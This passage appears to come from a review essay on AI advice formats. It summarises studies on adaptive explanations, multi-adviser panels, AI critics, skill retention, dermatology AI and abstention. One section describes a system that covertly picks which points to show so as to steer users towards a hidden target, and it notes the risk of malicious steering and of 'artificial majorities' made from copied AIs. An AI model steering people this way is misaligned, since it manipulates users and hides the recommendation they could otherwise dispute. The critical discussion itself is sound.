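A language model can also comment on another AI's prediction point by point. In Li, Zhu and colleagues' *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They saw a statistical model's prediction, which was right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then explained how each fact about the person might have affected the prediction. Some of its points supported the prediction and others counted against it, so the result resembled a recommendation with pros and cons.

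The first experiment had 284 participants. Some saw all the points together, others saw them one after another in random order, and the rest saw only the prediction. Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance did not differ significantly between the three groups in either task. Li and colleagues suspect that the full list was too much to absorb and that the random order made the useful points easy to miss.

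They then built an adaptive version that picks the points for each case:

1. It estimates what the person would have answered alone, and combines this with the AI's prediction to get a target answer. Such combinations are often more accurate than either the person or the AI.
2. It predicts how each point would shift the person's answer, based on how people reacted in the first experiment.
3. It shows the point most likely to lead the person towards the target, asks whether they agree with it, and continues until no remaining point is likely to help.

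In a second experiment with 844 people, the adaptive version significantly reduced over-reliance in both tasks and did not significantly change under-reliance compared with the other AI formats. In the income task, people who used the adaptive version were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction. In the reoffending task, Li and colleagues report that its users were more accurate than people who worked alone or were shown the points in any other way, but not more accurate than people who saw only the prediction.

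People read fewer points with the adaptive version. On income, they read about three per case, compared with five when the points appeared in random order. The adaptive version still did better when the other groups read about as many points, so the choice of points mattered as well as their number.

This method relies on a second verdict hidden from the user, though it looks like a way to reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other. On income questions, 64% of the points shown supported the AI when its prediction matched the target, compared with 11% when it didn't. If the AI predicted that someone had a high income, the system might mention that person's professional job to encourage the user to agree, or their youth or lack of schooling to encourage the user to disagree.

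Li and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious designer could steer people just as easily towards a different target. They did not test simply showing people the target answer, which might have worked equally well. An owner can argue with an assistant that openly recommends Brook, but won't know there is a recommendation to dispute if they read only the points that favour Brook and believe them to be a fair selection.

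### Panels of AI advisers

An assistant could consult several advisers, which may or may not disagree, instead of one critic told to disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions about income, reoffending or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time.

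Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. Accuracy on income was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and the median on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. The difference on reoffending was not significant, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

Part of the benefit probably comes from having more information rather than from hearing opposition. If the AIs made independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The true figures would be lower because these AIs had learned from the same data and presumably shared some mistakes. Still, people might have done better by always following the majority.

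Disagreement within the panel made people more independent. The table shows what people with three advisers did when the majority contradicted their first answer:

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct majority: all three agreed | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Accepted a correct majority: two against one | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Resisted a wrong majority: all three agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
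| Resisted a wrong majority: two against one | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When an AI dissented, people kept more of their right answers, but also more of their wrong ones. When people initially disagreed with the majority of the AIs, their final accuracy on the income task was somewhat lower after a split verdict than after a unanimous one, and not significantly different on the other tasks. The researchers did not assign the splits at random, and the AIs probably disagreed more on hard questions, so these results can't isolate the effect of the dissent.

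When people had five AI advisers, a single dissenter significantly reduced how often they switched to the majority's answer in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. After a four-to-one split, people were more accurate than before the advice in all three tasks. After a three-to-two split they were not, and their confidence fell in the income and reoffending tasks.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but near-even splits also contain less information. If the AIs' mistakes were independent and both answers equally likely to begin with, opposing votes would cancel out. A four-to-one majority would then be right 93% of the time, the same as three advisers who all agreed, and a three-to-two majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. But on income, people switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time after a three-to-two split,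 compared with 54% when a single AI contradicted them.

An owner who asks three assistants about Aldine and gets three recommendations to sign should ask how independent the assistants are, because three copies of one model are closer to one vote than three. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could use copied AIs to create an "artificial majority". In their income task, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but felt less in charge of their decisions than people with one or five.

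### When people stop listening

In the conversations that Chiang and colleagues collected, groups often answered the AI devil's advocate's questions, and some members praised them. But when it repeated an argument or kept asking about facts that nobody had, as it sometimes did, groups mocked it or decided to ignore it. One member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A current model should repeat itself less than the GPT-3.5 model used here, but it can still run out of good objections if it has to keep objecting.

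Timing was a problem in the groups with seniors and juniors. One senior in the 2025 experiment found the AI a useful trigger at first but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on. Juniors who used the relay complained about waiting up to eight messages for the AI to post their point, by which time the conversation might have moved on. When objections arrive on a schedule, their timing also doesn't show how important they are.

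Opposition can be unpleasant even when it is useful. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, members of groups with the interactive critic of the AI were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. They did not report significantly more mental effort, so the discomfort probably came from the arguing itself.

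Suh and colleagues worry that people used to agreeable assistants will abandon a critical one, and suggest starting with simple challenges and making them harder as users adapt. Another approach is to criticise less often. Suppose a critic takes up ten minutes of four people's time per decision and improves one decision in twenty. Each improvement then takes more than thirteen hours of staff time, which might be worthwhile when choosing a supplier but not a meeting room. The junior who wanted to save energy was right about any decision where nobody would change their mind, or where changing it would hardly matter.

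## Retained skill, professional users and assistants in everyday use

Working through opposing arguments that don't change the current decision may still be worth the time if it makes the user better at deciding alone. Most AI experiments so far can't show whether this happens, because they scored people while the AI was still helping them.

### What people keep when the AI is gone

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. They tested each of eight nutrition facts with three questions, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. For example, someone who learned from the second question that avocados contain a lot of fat could use that fact to answer the third, which showed different meals.

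They tested three AI formats in separate experiments, each with between 221 and 268 people. On some questions the same people had no AI and learned only whether they were right. The scores show how much of the possible improvement people achieved, so 0.34 is roughly a third of the way from their first score to a perfect one:

| What the AI showed | Improvement with the AI | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards on questions without AI |
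|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, once the person had answered | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| An explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Every format improved the answers people gave with the AI's help, but only the explanation alone taught them significantly more than simple feedback did. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that without a recommendation, people had to work out which meal the explanation favoured, and so thought harder about it. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned the most.

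This is good evidence that leaving out a verdict can help people learn, but the explanation was a single fact that pointed to one meal, not a set of argued alternatives, and the AI was always right. In the supplier example, the equivalent would be to delete "sign with Aldine" from answer 2 and keep the saving and the steady orders. People might learn less from arguments on both sides, especially if some were misleading. Sessions typically took about six minutes, so the experiment could not show whether the knowledge lasted. The explanation-only screen also had arrows pointing to the explanation, while those on the other AI screens pointed to the answer.

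Answering before seeing the AI's explanation did not help people learn, which counts somewhat against the idea that an assistant should ask for the user's view before giving its own. In the same experiment, people did learn (0.35) when they answered and were then given an explanation and told whether they were right. With the AI's explanation, they weren't told whether they were right, and the instructions said the AI was sometimes wrong. People may pay more attention to an explanation once they know they have made a mistake, and an assistant can seldom tell them that for certain.

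An assistant may not have to withhold its recommendation to teach, if it gives more useful reasons. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. An ordinary explanation justified the AI's choice, such as Pilates. A contrastive explanation said why Pilates suited the character better than, say, resistance training, which a model of lay people's answers had picked out as a likely choice. Participants answered five questions alone, fourteen with the AI and five more alone:

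| What people saw | Correct afterwards, alone | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with a likely choice did significantly better afterwards, without the AI, than those who saw only reasons for the AI's choice. The gain was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. While the AI was helping, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56% and 58% respectively. Taking these averages at face value, people shown the contrast are two points less accurate with the AI's help but eight points more accurate when deciding alone, so the contrast would improve overall accuracy for anyone who makes more than one in five such decisions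 alone. The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who did very badly with the AI's help but had no such rule for people without it.

Over-reliance did not fall, probably because of how the researchers designed the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise people were likely to choose and contrasted it with an even worse one, so someone who compared the two carefully would still have chosen wrongly. People who saw the contrast with a likely choice copied the AI's mistakes as often as people who saw only its reasons, but they felt more autonomous than that group and about as autonomous as people with no AI.

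The bicycle maker's assistant could use the same method by guessing that the owner will favour Aldine for its price and explaining why Brook's ten-day delivery matters more. This would teach the owner something only if the assistant was right about Brook.

### Losing a skill and checking advice

Both experiments measured how well beginners learned, so they don't show whether people who can already do a task would lose the skill. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which people had relied for years on software for managing fixed assets, and it became apparent that their accounting skills had declined once the software was gone. People fear this kind of harm from AI assistants, but the case doesn't compare formats. The software did the work, and nobody tried a version that set out the arguments and left the work to the accountants.

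*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a related skill, telling good advice from bad, in a classroom experiment. University students each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to it. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, for example because they cited invented references or recommended irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to justify each decision in writing.

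Students who had to justify their decisions accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, while the other students accepted 65% and 81%. Since half of the suggestions were flawed, the share of correct decisions was about 73% with the requirement and 58% without it. Unlike most formats that withhold a verdict, the requirement reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions without increasing rejection of sound ones, so it would have helped however often the AI was right.

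It is less clear why requiring written justifications worked. Many of the justifications were superficial, and students often lacked the knowledge to spot a flaw. Having to write anything may have been enough to stop them from accepting suggestions automatically. The experiment did not test students later without the requirement, so they may have gone back to their old habits.

### Doctors, lay people and moles

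Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a member of the public. Professionals might be less easily misled by an AI's verdict, because they can check it against what they know. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied both groups but gave them different tasks. The 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, which was right for ten of the twelve images each person judged. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

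| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would do more harm than good only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. They persuaded people even when dermatologists rated them as poor. One explanation supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by describing an unusual but harmless mole as asymmetrical, which a lay reader could easily believe.

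The second task was much harder. In it, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions made almost no difference. Written explanations helped the physicians least of the four formats, though not significantly less than the prediction alone.

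Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians from the AI's errors. That may be partly true, since medical students who did the same task followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. But wrong advice can lower accuracy only when the physician would otherwise have been right, and these physicians were usually wrong to begin with. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another on the AI's advice would have looked as resistant as one who ignored it.

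A similar problem affects the finding that weaker participants deferred more. The researchers classed people as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. This would include someone who rejected the AI's wrong answer and gave a different wrong one. People who know less will fall into that group more often even if they don't defer at all.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether people judged each image before or after seeing the AI's prediction. Final accuracy was about the same either way. But among physicians who got written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came first. This gives some support to asking doctors for their own diagnosis first, but it relies on the same weak classification.

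### What clinicians say they want

*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, 25 of whom had used AI tools. Many preferred to make up their own minds and then see whether the AI agreed. One melanographer, whose job is to take images of patients' skin and look for suspicious spots, called the AI "a reassuring little friend in clinic".

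An AI's second opinion is useful only if it can change a doctor's decision when the two disagree. One dermatologist would remove a worrying mole even if the AI classified it as benign. That may be sensible, because a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary operation, but it means the AI could change that doctor's decisions only about moles that seemed harmless. Other dermatologists hoped a second opinion would spare some patients an operation, which would require them to trust the AI when it classified a worrying mole as benign.

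The clinicians' main worry was about beginners, who have the most to gain from an AI's verdict but are the least able to notice when it is wrong, and may never learn to manage without it. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* describes a comparison of 652 physicians with three AI models. Expert dermatologists diagnosed 74.2% of the cases correctly and the best model 72.2%, which was better than physicians with less than three years' experience. An expert who copied that model would do slightly worse, while a beginner would do better in the short term but get less practice.

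Some of the melanographers had seen new colleagues rely heavily on the AI, and one wondered whether she would lose her own skills if it disappeared. But another said she had relied on it most when she started and less as she gained experience, as one would hope with a good teacher. These are impressions rather than measurements, drawn from interviews in 2023 and early 2024, and Partridge recruited many of the clinicians through the research team's own contacts.

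Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice may do more to preserve experts' skills than to teach beginners. Gajos and Mamykina found no learning when people answered first, but they measured whether people picked up new facts. An expert who examines every mole unaided before switching on the AI is practising a skill they already have. No experiment described here tested whether that practice prevents skill loss.

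Research on professionals also provides little evidence yet about giving them arguments without a verdict. The four formats that Xu and colleagues compared all included the AI's prediction. The skin-lesion app from Le and colleagues, which gives evidence but no verdict, is closer to Miller's proposal. *Domain 2* describes a study in which each participant makes diagnoses with this kind of display and with one that gives a recommendation, then compares the two in an interview. One question is whether participants used any evidence they had found in the image themselves.

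People's ratings of how much in control they feel may depend on whether they have tried both displays. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, each person gave this rating after using only one format. Ratings did not differ significantly between people who saw a recommendation and people who saw evidence for every price, although Miller expected the second format to give people more control. People who saw unlabelled evidence gave significantly lower ratings. Hiding the answer evidently isn't enough to make people feel in control, and can make them feel less in control if the remaining evidence is hard to use.

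### When the assistant gives no advice

An assistant can also withhold its advice on some questions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 people in the analysis made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

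For one group, the AI always gave advice. For the other, it replied "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, which the researchers picked at random. They had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed likely to help. On the last two decisions, everyone got a recommendation. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option:

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
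|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of user was significant, but the fall among less confident users was not significant by itself in the main analysis. Less confident users outnumbered self-rated experts by about three to one, so the two changes nearly cancelled out across the whole sample. A company that looked only at its average user would conclude that abstaining made no difference.

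Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of reconciling the AI's advice with their own views, and that abstention gives them a rest. Their questionnaire came after the last decision, so it can't show that feeling less burdened made people more willing to accept advice. Another possible explanation is that self-rated experts stopped listening because the AI kept correcting good choices. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the AI told the other group to choose a different good option from the one they might already have picked.

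Accepting more advice isn't necessarily better, either. On the last two decisions, someone who had already chosen a good option could only switch to another good one. Wolczynski and colleagues do report exploratory evidence that abstention helped people who rated their own financial skills highly accept advice that would improve their decisions.

Argued alternatives are also much more helpful than no advice. A user who doesn't know how to choose a credit card would at least learn from a list of pros and cons that the interest rate matters more than the free luggage. But a confident user might find the list as tiring as a recommendation, because it takes longer to read and they still have to reconcile it with what they already think.

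### Assistants in everyday use

Outside experiments, people decide whether to ask an AI and what to ask it. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (Choi, 2026) gives a hint of how much that matters, though from a pilot with only 29 people. Participants considered whether a company should tell its customers about a product defect. Ten could not use AI, ten could if they wished, and nine had to. Everyone was told to consider counterarguments and other points of view.

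Coders who did not know which group each answer came from counted the distinct perspectives in it, such as legal or technical ones. They found an average of 2.3 among people who had to use AI and 0.87 in each of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of counterarguments people gave to their own positions. Most people in every group favoured telling the customers. On this evidence, an AI may add considerations without making people argue against their own positions.

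The pilot can't establish even that much. Choi recruited the three groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so those who signed up to use AI may have differed from the rest. With nine people and widely spread scores, two or three thorough answers could account for much of the gap. Some of the extra perspectives may also have come straight from the AI and so reflect what people read, not how they thought. Only one of the ten people who were free to use AI reported doing so, another sign that people often pass up optional help.

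The way an assistant asks for a decision can also affect what the user chooses. Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing assistants usually give a long list of revisions and then ask only whether to apply them all. The user can accept everything with a single word, but choosing among the suggestions takes effort for each one. An assistant that presents balanced arguments about Aldine and Brook could undo their effect by ending with "Shall I draft the contract with Aldine?"

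Developers of general-purpose assistants have to set rules for millions of users at once. A developer might instruct its assistant to give both sides of a contested question, or to leave a personal choice to the user. Such an instruction describes how the assistant should behave, but not how that behavior affects users. The abstention experiment suggests that a single rule could suit some users and put others off.

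A developer could measure the results by randomly assigning users either an assistant that answers "which would you pick?" or one that sets out only the arguments. Months later, it could ask both groups what they chose, whether the choice suited them and how they would approach a similar one alone. None of the studies described here did this, so they provide no outcome data on decisions such as whether to take a job in another city or stay near an ageing parent.
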